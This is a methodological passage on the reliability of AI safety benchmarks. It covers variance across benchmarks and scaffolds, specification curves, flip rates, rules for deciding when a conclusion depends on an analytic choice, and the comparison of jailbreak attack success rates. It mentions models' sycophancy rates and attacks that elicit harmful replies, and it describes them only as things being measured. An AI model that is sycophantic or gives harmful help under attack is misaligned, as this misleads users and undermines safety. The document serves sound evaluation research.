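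### How much of a score comes from the benchmark

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran these four benchmarks on six models, in their versions of February 2026. Each model answered in four set-ups:

- In the direct set-up, the model received the question and answered it.
- In ReAct, it could reason in steps and use simple tools such as a calculator.
- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first could revise it once.
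- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part separately and then combined the answers.

Gringras collected 62,808 replies and analysed 60,112. Most of the exclusions were 2,000 sycophancy replies recorded under Gemini 3 Pro that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the sycophancy results cover only five models. (The October 2026 version of the paper replaces older figures that still appear on the project's website and in a forum post.)

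Each reply scored 1 if it was safe by its benchmark's definition and 0 if it wasn't. Gringras then worked out how much of the variation in these scores each factor explains.

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Models doing better or worse on particular benchmarks | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Set-ups having different effects on different benchmarks | 1.5% |
| Set-up | 0.5% |
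| Set-ups having different effects on different models | 0.5% |
| Everything else, mainly differences between individual questions | 77.6% |

The choice of benchmark explains about 33 times as much of the variation in scores as the set-up does, mostly because average scores differ between benchmarks. In the direct set-up, 90.8% of replies were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on the sycophancy questions. If every model had scored 57 points lower on sycophancy than on BBQ, the benchmark's share would still be large, even though the benchmarks would rank the models identically. The sycophancy questions may be harder, since Gringras didn't match the benchmarks for difficulty.

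The second and third rows matter more for comparing models. Models differ in which benchmarks they do better on, and this explains slightly more of the variation (1.9%) than the overall differences between models do (1.5%). A ranking from one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another.

The set-up can still do harm despite its small share. Map-reduce lowered the share of safe replies by 7.3 points on average, while the other two set-ups lowered it by less than a point each. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a TruthfulQA score that varied by 47.5 points across the four set-ups.

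### The same questions in another format

A benchmark's result can also change with the format of its questions, even if their content stays the same. Gringras gave five of the models the same 220 questions with and without answer options.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (70) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (30) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
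| BBQ (60) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI (10) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test (50) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the models looked 5 to 20 points safer when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice. The ranking of the models also changed. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy more often than Claude Opus 4.6 in the multiple-choice form (57% against 42%) but less often in the open-ended form (60% against 75%).

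A program read off the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the judge rather than the format. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a property of the whole measuring procedure and doesn't claim that the models become safer when the options are removed. If users will type free text, the open-ended version is closer to what the evaluators want to know, provided they have checked its judge.

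### What a reliability of 0.251 permits one to say

Developers and regulators might like a single safety score, such as a model's average over several benchmarks. Gringras estimated how well such an average would carry over to other benchmarks and set-ups of the same kind. The measure is the generalizability coefficient, G:

G = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mb/n_b + σ²_ms/n_s + σ²_mbs/(n_b·n_s))

Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' underlying averages, which reflects differences between models that would persist regardless of the benchmarks and set-ups used. The other variances describe how much a model's relative position shifts with the benchmark (mb), the set-up (ms) and the combination of the two (mbs). Averaging over more benchmarks (n_b) or set-ups (n_s) reduces these shifts, and this study uses four of each.

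G was 0.251. If someone repeated the study with four other benchmarks and four other set-ups, the models' new averages should correlate with the old ones at only about 0.25. The lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, while the part that depends on the particular benchmarks and set-ups has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Most of this second part comes from the benchmarks. Gringras projects that G would be 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 set-ups.

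These are only point estimates, and the 95% interval for G runs from 0.000 to 0.879. The average would not help predict which model does better on other benchmarks if G were at the bottom of that range, but would be good enough for most purposes if it were at the top. The interval is so wide because the calculation uses only five models, leaving out Gemini because it lacks sycophancy results.

The estimate is also unstable. It rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and to 0.37 under a method that can include Gemini. It was 0.00 before Gringras excluded the faulty records. The intervals for these estimates all start at zero and reach at least 0.75.

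The data are consistent with this average safety score being either useless or good, so nobody could justify releasing or withholding a model by pointing to it. The study doesn't show that an average safety score is unreliable. G also depends on which models are in the comparison. Adding a model that is much less safe on every benchmark would raise G, even if the benchmarks were no better at separating the original five.

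### What an average can hide

The sycophancy results under map-reduce are the clearest case of opposite effects cancelling out.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
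| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A team that saw only the last row would conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy, and a developer using Opus would then miss a large decline.

Averaging over benchmarks hides effects in the same way. Llama 4's average over all four benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points under map-reduce. Its score rose by 18.8 points on sycophancy, and Gringras's tables imply a rise of about 9 points on XSTest and OR-Bench and a fall of about 7 on BBQ and TruthfulQA combined. The 9-point rise itself hides a drop in refusals of unsafe requests, from 94.4% in the direct set-up to 83.2% under map-reduce. The score still rose because Llama 4 also answered more of the safe requests, which outnumber the unsafe ones three to one.

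A simple way to find such effects is to recalculate the average with one benchmark left out at a time. Applied to the 7.3-point fall under map-reduce, Gringras's published rates give these approximate results:

| Benchmark left out | Change under map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|
| None | −7.3 |
| BBQ | −7 |
| Sycophancy | −9 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −11 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.5 |

Every version shows a fall, but its size depends heavily on TruthfulQA, where the score dropped from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras's main specification curve leaves out sycophancy or XSTest and OR-Bench, but never TruthfulQA. Part of the TruthfulQA drop probably comes from the format, because the answer options are mostly lost when map-reduce splits a question into separate calls. In a test on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for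 Llama 4.

The average also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Gringras's average counts every reply equally, so TruthfulQA and BBQ, with about 800 questions each, count for more than the two benchmarks with 500. If each benchmark had the same weight, the fall would be about 5 points instead of 7.3. Neither weighting is wrong, but a team that reports an average should say which weighting it used and also show the result for each benchmark.

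### When two attack success rates can be compared

Two benchmarks for the same property can still produce rates that don't belong side by side. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often draw conclusions from such rates without good grounds. An observed attack success rate is an estimate of some underlying probability, and researchers who compare two rates really want to compare the probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make this legitimate:

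- *Conceptual coherence* means that the two probabilities are worth comparing. To establish this, researchers have to state what counts as success, which population of requests they mean and under what conditions the model is tested.
- *Measurement validity* means that each observed rate is a sound estimate of its probability.

Comparisons commonly break the first condition by allowing each attack a different number of attempts. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for GCG on the same model. It generated 392 replies per request for its own attack and selected the one most likely to count as a success, but generated only one reply per request for GCG. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this kind of comparison to comparing two-year survival under one treatment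 with three-year survival under another.

The same mistake could reverse the order of A and B. Suppose A always gives harmful help on 75 of the 400 requests and has a 1.5% chance of doing so on each of the other 325. With one reply per request, its expected rate is 20%. With ten replies per request, and a success counted whenever at least one is harmful, its expected rate is 30%. A then looks worse than B, which has a rate of 28% with one reply per request.

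The original comparison meets the first condition, because A and B answered the same requests once each, at default settings and under one definition of harm. It is less certain to meet the second, because some of the requests may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 "harmful" requests from an earlier study and found that it included questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. For the ten requests about political activities, they judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, would be borderline in seven and would be plainly acceptable in two.

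Suppose 60 of the 400 requests to A and B are harmless in this way, and that A answered 20 of them and B answered 50. Without those requests, A's rate is 60 out of 340 (17.6%) and B's is 62 out of 340 (18.2%). Almost the whole gap came from B answering more of the harmless requests, which most users would count in its favour.

The second condition also fails if the judge makes different errors on A and B, even if it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. Its errors are mostly missed harmful replies for one model and mostly false alarms for the other, so the rates expected from its labels are 46% and 60%.

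Chouldechova and colleagues also reject the idea that using an identical procedure would settle these problems. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's requests, the test no longer measures the same thing in the old and new models. Conversely, a fair comparison of toxic speech in English and French needs different requests in each language, based on a shared definition of toxic speech.

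The two conditions are meant to be sufficient, so a comparison that fails one of them may still reach the right conclusion. Validity is also a matter of degree. No plausible difference in judge errors would reverse a gap of 58 points or more, like the one between the two attacks that Wan and colleagues tested, but an 8-point gap is much easier to reverse.

### Why one benchmark gives 90% and another 30%

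Results for the same property can differ widely between benchmarks. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 studies of attacks on language models, some of which claimed success rates above 90%. On their own benchmark, *GuidedBench*, the best of ten attacks averaged about 30%.

They had found four kinds of defect in six existing sets of requests. Models had no reason to refuse some requests, some were framed by an artificial story, some had answers with an equally good harmless use, and some were too vague to have a definite answer. They selected 200 requests from 1,823 and reworded most of those 200.

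The scoring also changed. Each request has its own list of things that a harmful answer would have to contain, 4.3 on average, and a reply's score is the share of them that it includes. A reply with two of four counts as half a success, where a yes-or-no judge might have counted it as a full one. Because the requests and the scoring both changed, the drop from 90% to 30% can't show how much either of them inflated the older rates. The 30% is also an average of only two Llama models, which scored 17% and 42%.

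The ranking of attacks varied less than their success rates. When Huang and colleagues scored the replies with several methods based on language models, the attacks came out in broadly the same order. When they used a list of refusal phrases instead, the order nearly reversed for attacks that don't need access to a model's internals. All the target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

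The way Huang and colleagues chose requests affects comparisons between models. They kept a request in the main set only if all the models they planned to attack refused it when asked plainly, so those models start with a rate near zero. A model not used in the selection may answer some of the plain requests, and would look less safe partly for that reason. Evaluators who adopt a second benchmark should find out whether its makers used A or B to choose the requests.

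The published results by topic range from 30% for illegal ways of making money to 4% for terrorism. However, each topic's total appears to have been divided by 12, because the fractions fit that divisor and not the actual number of requests, which varies from 4 to 27 per topic. Dividing by the listed number of requests gives about 13% for money and 8% for terrorism, and the range across all topics narrows to roughly 8% to 20%.

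Even correct rates by topic wouldn't show that a model is more vulnerable on one topic than another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the requests on one topic may be easier to refuse. The comparison makes sense if the requests on each topic represent what real users ask, because the rates then describe how often the model gives harmful help in practice.

### Checking the gap between A and B

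When the team runs a second benchmark of the same property, it should keep the model settings, number of replies and definition of harm the same, and compare the gaps between the models across the two benchmarks instead of the rates. Suppose the second benchmark has 300 requests, and A gives harmful replies to 36 (12%) and B to 48 (16%). These rates may be lower than on the first benchmark because the requests are easier to refuse, so they don't show that the models have become safer.

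The gap on the second benchmark is 4 points, with a 95% interval of about −1.5 to 9.5. That this interval includes zero does not show that the second benchmark contradicts the first. Comparing the benchmarks requires the difference between their gaps, which is 8 − 4 = 4 points, with an interval of about −4 to 12. The benchmarks may agree or disagree, and finding out would take more requests.

Leaving out one category at a time needs no new replies, so the team can do it for the original benchmark first. The counts might look like this:

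| Category | Requests | A's harmful replies | B's harmful replies | Gap without this category (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 20 | 48 | 1.3 |
| Misinformation | 100 | 28 | 30 | 10.0 |
| Cybercrime | 100 | 18 | 19 | 10.3 |
| All others | 100 | 14 | 15 | 10.3 |

Here nearly the whole gap comes from copyright, so "B reproduces copyrighted text more often than A" describes the result much better than "B is less safe than A". The copyright results also changed most with the judge's prompt in Zhang's experiment, so the team should check those labels first. Leaving out one category at a time can fail to show that a gap comes from two categories, because either one is enough to keep the gap visible. The table of counts by category would still show this.

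Before treating a second benchmark as independent evidence, the team also has to remove the requests it shares with the first. Benchmark makers often reuse each other's material. GuidedBench, for example, draws on six earlier sets, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Huang and colleagues reworded most of the requests, so a search for identical text would miss many of the matches, and the team needs to look for requests with the same meaning as well. Overlap can also occur within a study. Gringras planned to run a follow-up experiment on new questions, but all 600 of its questions had already appeared in the main experiment.

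Suppose that 120 of the 300 requests in the second benchmark also appear in the first, and that A gave 19 harmful replies to these shared requests and B gave 31. On the 180 new requests, each model gave 17 harmful replies, so the gap is zero and the agreement between the benchmarks came entirely from the shared requests. With only 180 requests, the interval for the gap runs from about −6 to 6 points. A gap as large as 8 points looks unlikely on the new requests, but a smaller one is still possible.

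## Should the choices be varied one at a time or all together?

Changing one choice at a time, with everything else at its primary setting, is enough only if no choice's effect depends on another choice. Statisticians call such dependence an *interaction*, and evaluators can detect it only by changing both choices in the same specification.

### Two harmless changes that reverse the gap together

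Suppose the team judges A's and B's saved replies at 512 and 256 tokens, using both the original judge and a stricter one that labels a reply harmful only if it contains complete, usable instructions.

| Limit | Original judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | A 20%, B 28% (gap 8) | A 10%, B 14% (gap 4) |
| 256 tokens | A 15.5%, B 24% (gap 8.5) | A 8%, B 5% (gap −3) |

A one-at-a-time analysis covers three of the four combinations, and B looks worse in all of them. It misses the strict judge at 256 tokens, where A looks worse. In this example, B's replies open with background, while A's get to the instructions quickly. At 256 tokens, the original judge can still classify B's replies as attempts to help, but the strict judge finds no complete instructions in them.

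If the two effects simply added up, the strict judge would take 4 points off the gap and the shorter limit would add 0.5, leaving 4.5. The interaction is the difference between this prediction and the actual gap:

interaction = gap(both changed) − gap(judge only) − gap(limit only) + gap(neither)

Here the interaction is −3 − 4 − 8.5 + 8 = −7.5 points. The reversed gap of −3 points is based on only 32 harmful replies from A and 20 from B, so its 95% interval runs from about −6.4 to 0.4. This is weak evidence that A is worse under the two changes, but B no longer looks worse either. The team can get an interval for the interaction by resampling requests and keeping all eight labels for each request together.

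Finding the least favourable option for each choice separately and then running only those together would miss the smallest gap here. The shorter limit widens the gap when it changes alone, so this method would combine the strict judge with 512 tokens and find a gap of 4 points.

The individual models' rates are a better warning than the gap between them. The shorter limit lowered both rates by at least 4 points, and the gap stayed about the same only because the two drops were nearly equal. They may not be nearly equal under another judge.

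### What a full grid costs

A full grid contains every combination of options. Three judges, three output-length limits and two benchmarks make 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications, while changing one choice at a time needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6. With ten choices of two options each, a full grid has 1,024 specifications, while changing one at a time needs 11.

The work doesn't grow in proportion to the number of specifications, though, because many of them use the same replies. Suppose the benchmarks are HarmBench, with 400 requests, and StrongREJECT, with 313. If two models each answer all 713 requests, they produce 1,426 replies. The team saves each reply once and cuts copies of it to the two shorter limits. Three judges then score all three versions of each reply, for a total of 1,426 × 9 = 12,834 judgments.

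Changing one choice at a time needs the same 1,426 replies as the full grid. It needs 4,626 judgments: 800 for the primary specification, 3,200 for the other judges and limits, and 626 for the second benchmark. The full grid needs fewer than three times as many judgments.

The actual number of judgments is lower still, because each judge has to score a short reply only once. In the earlier example of A and B, cutting 800 replies at 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens gives 1,120 different texts to judge instead of 2,400. The same proportion would reduce the 12,834 judgments to about 6,000.

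| Choice | What another option requires |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap count, interval formula, treatment of unreadable verdicts, cutoff for a judge's score | Computation only |
| Judge model, judge prompt, judge window, length of the saved reply | New verdicts |
| Temperature, system prompt, a length limit stated in the prompt, another benchmark | New replies and new verdicts |

Let N be the number of replies in one run of the requests from every benchmark. If the other choices that need new replies have G combinations, those that need only new verdicts have V, and those that need only computation have C, then

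replies = N·G, judgments = N·G·V, specifications per benchmark = G·V·C

In the example, G and C are both 1 and V is 9, which gives 9 specifications per benchmark and 18 in all. A fourth judge would add 4,278 judgments. A second temperature would double the replies to 2,852 and the judgments to 25,668. Crossing choices from the first two rows therefore takes little extra work unless one of the judges is a person.

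### Building and reading a specification curve

A team can read 18 results in a table, but larger grids need a graph. To draw a specification curve, the analyst calculates the result for every specification, sorts the results by size and plots them from left to right with their intervals. Marks below each point show which options produced it.

The upper part of the graph shows whether all results fall on the same side of the value that decides the conclusion, such as a gap of zero. The marks below show which choices matter. If one judge's marks cluster at the left end, that judge tends to give low results.

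Gringras, who compared three set-ups with sending questions directly to a model, listed 29 analytic choices in advance. The primary curve varies three of them:

- which benchmarks to include (all four, all but sycophancy, or all but XSTest and OR-Bench)
- which models to include (all six, all but Claude Opus, or all but DeepSeek)
- whether to count unreadable answers as unsafe or leave them out

This gives 18 specifications. An exploratory curve varies nine choices and has 384.

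Each point on the curve is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a safe reply under a set-up divided by the odds for direct questions. The odds are the share of safe replies divided by the share of unsafe ones, so a ratio below 1 means fewer safe replies than with direct questions. For map-reduce, the 18 odds ratios run from 0.51 to 0.73. At those ratios, a model that gave safe replies to 75% of direct questions would give them between 60% and 69% of the time under map-reduce.

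Specification curves become harder to read as the number of specifications grows. Linde and colleagues give the example of a study that claimed hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Simonsohn and colleagues ran 1,728 specifications on it but plotted only 250. Even with 144 specifications, Linde and colleagues could barely match the results to the choices behind them.

They propose drawing a tree instead. It divides the specifications by the choice that best separates high results from low ones, divides each branch the same way, and then drops the splits that explain little. In the hurricane example, the tree showed that only one combination of four choices consistently gave negative estimates. A tree for the four gaps between A and B would split first by judge, then by length limit under the strict judge only.

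### What the share of significant specifications showed

In Gringras's primary curve, the difference from direct questions was significant at the 5% level in all 18 specifications for map-reduce, 15 for multi-agent and 12 for ReAct. The map-reduce result supports the claim that map-reduce lowers the average safety score on these benchmarks. In the exploratory curve, map-reduce significantly lowers the score in 233 of the 256 specifications that include it (91%).

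The 18 results are far from independent, because they reuse the same replies. All of them also include TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which map-reduce did the most damage. Gringras points out that the counts do not test the curve as a whole. Such a test would shuffle the set-up labels many times, redraw the entire curve each time and check how often chance gives results as extreme. The registered plan called for 500 shuffles and 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, many more than Gringras ran.

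The 12 out of 18 result for ReAct does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that ReAct makes models less safe. The estimated loss is only 0.8 points, within the 2-point range that Gringras decided in advance to treat as negligible. With about 15,000 replies per set-up, even a loss that small can be significant. The loss stops being significant when Opus is left out, partly because the estimate falls to 0.5 points and partly because there is less data.

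A count of significant specifications needs to state the direction of the effect, as the multi-agent results show. The multi-agent configuration lowered the average score by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but it significantly raised the score in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications. The exploratory curve covers only five models and varies more choices than the main analysis, so the sign of this small effect depends on the analysis.

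A curve also can't show how the results depend on a choice it holds fixed. The 12 specifications that include XSTest and OR-Bench all use the same judge for those two benchmarks. When Gringras replaced that judge with a keyword-based refusal detector in five separate exploratory analyses, two of the findings reversed. One measure of DeepSeek's behaviour fell by 14.2 points with the keyword detector but rose by 3.6 with the judge.

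A specification curve also cannot reveal a mistake that every specification shares. In a side experiment, Gringras's scoring program looked for a single capital letter as the answer and sometimes picked up the word "I". This error contributed to a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after the correction. Gringras found the error by reading the replies, not from the specification curve.

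### How often settings alone can reverse a comparison

In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often a comparison between two models reverses when only the test settings change. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Qwen, Mistral and Yi) on up to 295 questions from each of five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BBQ, XSTest, ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) and CrowS-Pairs (social stereotypes).

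They varied the prompt template, how randomly the model chose its words, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the scoring method. A program either read the answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. Each benchmark had 48 valid combinations, except CrowS-Pairs, which had 12 because it can only be scored by comparing probabilities.

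For two models, let N₊ be the number of configurations in which the first scores higher, N₋ the number in which the second does, and |C| the total, including ties. The flip rate is

ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

Li and colleagues state that ρ is zero exactly when no two configurations put the models in opposite orders. This follows from the definition, since the smaller count is zero only if one of the models never scores higher. ρ reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the configurations split evenly. It is 1/4 for the four gaps between A and B, but zero for the three gaps from the one-at-a-time analysis.

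The table shows the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models. The "core" column leaves out two settings that are less well supported by common practice: a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and sampling with the most random word choice.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Answers read from text only | Core | Rankings that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 40.7% | 5 |
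| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 40.7% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 44.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 33.3% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations disagreed with the majority about one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any of the six possible rankings of the three models by choosing the settings, or five of them if the most random setting is excluded.

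Part of the instability comes from mixing two measures: the answer a model writes and the option to which it assigns the highest probability. These are different quantities, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. On TruthfulQA, no pair changed order when the researchers used only probabilities. But the flip rates for answers read from text are between 25% and 36%, so changing the scoring method can't explain all the reversals.

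The flip rate also ignores the size of a difference, so a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 50, and two models of nearly equal quality will often change places. The reported rates are for the least stable of three pairs, and the models are small by current standards. Li and colleagues chose the settings by hand, so 47.9% is not an estimate of how often published comparisons would reverse.

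Their results support varying the choices together. When the program read answers from text, interactions among the models and settings accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores. These percentages are rough because the researchers had only one score for each combination, but changing one setting at a time would have missed much of the variation.

### Objections to counting specifications

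The most basic objection is that the specifications are not a random sample. If B looks worse in 15 of 18 specifications, the probability that B is worse isn't 83%, because the team chose the 18. The most common result in a grid is no more likely to be right than any other. Linde and colleagues warn that a density plot, which shows only how often each result occurs, encourages readers to treat frequency as probability.

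Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, have AI agents run many plausible analyses of the same data. They then calculate the *m-value*, the probability that an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They applied this to a study in which human teams had all analysed the same data on immigration and support for the welfare state. 13.5% of the human analyses gave results as extreme as the most extreme 5% of the agents' analyses.

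The m-value is a probability because the agents provide a process to sample from, but it depends on which agents are used. In another experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents told to hold opposing beliefs about immigration tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. An m-value can show that an analysis is unusual, but an unusual analysis may still be the best one. A hand-picked grid has no sampling process, so its percentages are not probabilities.

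Indefensible specifications can also distort the count in either direction. Adding a poor fourth judge to the grid of 18 creates six more specifications that provide no evidence about the models. Agreement rises from 83% to 88% if the new judge always makes B look worse, and falls to 63% if it always makes A look worse.

Near-copies of an option cause a similar problem even when every option is defensible. If one judge makes B look worse and another makes A look worse, adding two rewordings of the first judge's prompt would turn an even split into a three-to-one majority with hardly any new evidence.

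Analysts can avoid poor specifications by writing down a reason for each option before running it, though reasonable people will still disagree about some options. Miao and colleagues asked three reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field to check each of 40 analyses for major errors. A majority passed 31, including analyses from both sides of each question, but agreement between reviewers was only 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

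Grouping the results by choice keeps near-copies from being overcounted. The team can average each judge model's results over the three prompts before comparing judge models, so that each model counts once. It should also show the range within each group, since averaging can hide a prompt that reverses the result.

Finally, the team should show the worst defensible case and name the choices behind it. Adding options can make this case worse but never better, so a single dubious option can determine it, and readers need to know which one did. For A and B, the worst case is a gap of −3 points, with the strict judge and 256 tokens. The team could argue that this combination is unfair, because a judge that requires complete instructions can't assess a reply that stops before they are complete. That is a good reason to exclude the combination, but it is much more convincing if the team gave it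 before seeing the result.

### When one at a time is enough

Varying a choice on its own is enough when it can't affect enough replies to matter, whatever the other settings are. In the earlier example, four of A's replies and four of B's were still unfinished at 2,048 tokens. A longer limit could therefore change at most eight verdicts, and the gap by at most 2 points, under any judge that labels identical texts identically. At 256 tokens, 248 replies were unfinished, so there is no such guarantee.

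They are also enough for a very large difference, such as the gap of at least 58 points between the two attacks that Wan and colleagues compared, because only an enormous interaction could reverse it. The bootstrap count doesn't need to be varied together with the other choices either, since it changes only the precision of the interval's endpoints.

An analysis should normally test every judge at every output-length limit, because the limit determines what the judge can read and the extra judgments take little compute. It should also test every judge on every benchmark, since a judge may handle some topics worse than others. For A and B, this means running all 18 combinations.

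Choices that need new replies, such as the temperature, can be changed one at a time around the primary specification. A second temperature then requires 800 replies and 800 judgments on the first benchmark, instead of the 1,426 replies and 12,834 judgments it would add to the full grid. If the new temperature changes either model's rate by several points, even if the gap between the models stays the same, the team should send the new replies to the other judges as well.

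## Which rule should decide that a conclusion depends on a choice?

Running all 18 specifications gives the team 18 gaps between A and B, and few will be identical. The team needs a rule for deciding which changes in the gap matter, and the right rule depends on what the team is claiming.

### Five candidate rules

| The conclusion depends on the choice if... | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
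| the sign of the gap reverses | "B is worse than A" | Misses a gap that shrinks from 8 points to 1 |
| the gap is no longer statistically significant | None | Confuses a smaller gap with less data |
| the result moves by more than a margin | "B is about 8 points worse" or "B's rate is about 28%" | Someone has to justify the margin |
| the rate crosses a limit | "B stays below 30%" | Treats a move from 29.9% to 30.1% like one from 20% to 40% |
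| a model's rank changes | "B is third out of ten" | Near-ties change places all the time |

A small gap can change sign by chance, so a reversal is established only if the interval for the new gap lies entirely on the other side of zero.

A model's rank can change between identical runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran the same judge configuration three times on the same answers to Arena-Hard, a general benchmark of 500 prompts. GPT-4.1 mini ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models, because several models ranked near it were within about two points of each other. On the leaderboards in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, between a fifth and three-quarters of adjacent positions were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because there were too few prompts. The team should therefore check the gap between each pair of models that matters rather than their ranks.

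### Why "no longer significant" is a poor rule

Finding that a result is significant with one judge but not with another does not show that it depends on the judge, because the difference between the two results may not itself be significant. Gelman and Stern explained this in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is Not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"* gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, which is statistically significant (p = 0.012). Another estimates an effect of 10 with the same standard error, which isn't. The difference between the two estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so chance could easily explain it.

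Two runs of the same experiment could produce p-values as different as 0.005 and 0.2, as Gelman points out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019). These p-values correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero, and the difference between the estimates is only 1.1 times its own standard error.

A benchmark result can lose significance just because there are fewer requests. Suppose the team drops a random half of its 400 requests and finds the same rates, 20% for A and 28% for B. The gap is still 8 points, but its 95% interval now runs from −0.3 to 16.3, so under the significance rule the conclusion would count as changed even though the rates are the same.

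A large sample causes the opposite problem. With 40,000 requests, a new judge could shrink the gap from 8 points to 1, and the result would still be significant because the interval, about 0.4 to 1.6, would exclude zero.

### Measuring the change directly

The solution is to estimate the change itself:

D = result under the alternative − result under the primary specification

The result can be a single model's rate or the gap between two models. Where possible, the team should compute the result under both choices from the same replies, because much of the sampling error then cancels out.

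Take the strict judge, which cut A's harmful replies from 80 to 40 and B's from 112 to 56. The gap fell from 8 points to 4, so D is −4. To get an interval for D, the team counts how the new labels change the gap on each request:

| What the strict judge relabelled as safe | Requests | Effect on B's count minus A's |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' replies | 29 | 0 |
| Only A's reply | 11 | +1 |
| Only B's reply | 27 | −1 |
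| Neither reply | 333 | 0 |

This gives D = (11 − 27)/400, or −4 points. If n₊ requests raise the gap by one and n₋ lower it by one, the standard error is

SE = √([(n₊ + n₋)/n − D²] / n)

The standard error (SE) of D is 1.53 points, so the 90% interval, D ± 1.645·SE, runs from −6.5 to −1.5. If the team had treated the two gaps as independent, the interval would have run from about −10 to 2, more than twice as wide. A paired bootstrap that keeps all four labels for each request together gives nearly the same result as the formula.

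When the alternative needs new replies to the same requests, the team can still pair the results by request. Another benchmark has different requests, so the results can't be paired. The variances of the two gaps then add, which makes the interval wider.

### Three possible verdicts

Suppose the team has decided that a change of up to 5 points is too small to matter. The 90% interval for D then leads to one of three verdicts:

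- **Not dependent:** the whole interval lies between −5 and 5.
- **Dependent:** the whole interval lies below −5 or above 5.
- **Undetermined:** the interval includes −5, 5 or both.

Three checks on the gap between A and B show how the rule works:

| Check | New gap (points) | D and its 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 4 | −4 [−6.5, −1.5] | Undetermined |
| Limit of 4,096 tokens | 7 | −1 [−2, 0] | Not dependent |
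| Another benchmark | −3 | −11 [−16, −6] | Dependent, with the sign reversed |

The strict judge almost certainly shrinks the gap, since the interval excludes zero. The result is still "undetermined" because the true change could be 2 points, which the team would ignore, or 6, which it wouldn't.

With the longer limit, A has six more harmful replies and B has two more. The gap may well have narrowed slightly, but the team can rule out a change of more than about 2 points.

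The new benchmark changes the gap by more than the margin, so the size of the gap depends on the benchmark. The new gap is −3 points, with a 95% interval of about −7 to 1, which isn't enough to show that A is worse. B doesn't look worse on this benchmark either.

The rule can be applied to Yorke's results, where scores run from 0 to 100 and a margin of 5 points has a similar meaning. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed the score by −0.49 points, with a 95% interval of −1.90 to 0.95. That interval lies within the margin, so the score would count as not dependent on this instruction. Asking for a verdict without reasoning, which also removed several other instructions, changed the score by −4.09 points. The 90% interval is about −5.4 to −2.7, which extends past −5, so that check is undetermined.

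For a claim about direction alone, the team needs to check only whether the gap shrinks by more than 5 points. If a new judge widened the gap from 8 points to 15, "B is worse than A" would be better supported than before, although "B is about 8 points worse" would no longer hold.

### The link to the equivalence test

A verdict of "not dependent" requires an *equivalence test*, which tests whether an effect is smaller than a stated margin. A non-significant result from an ordinary test isn't enough, because it may only mean that there were too few data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result.

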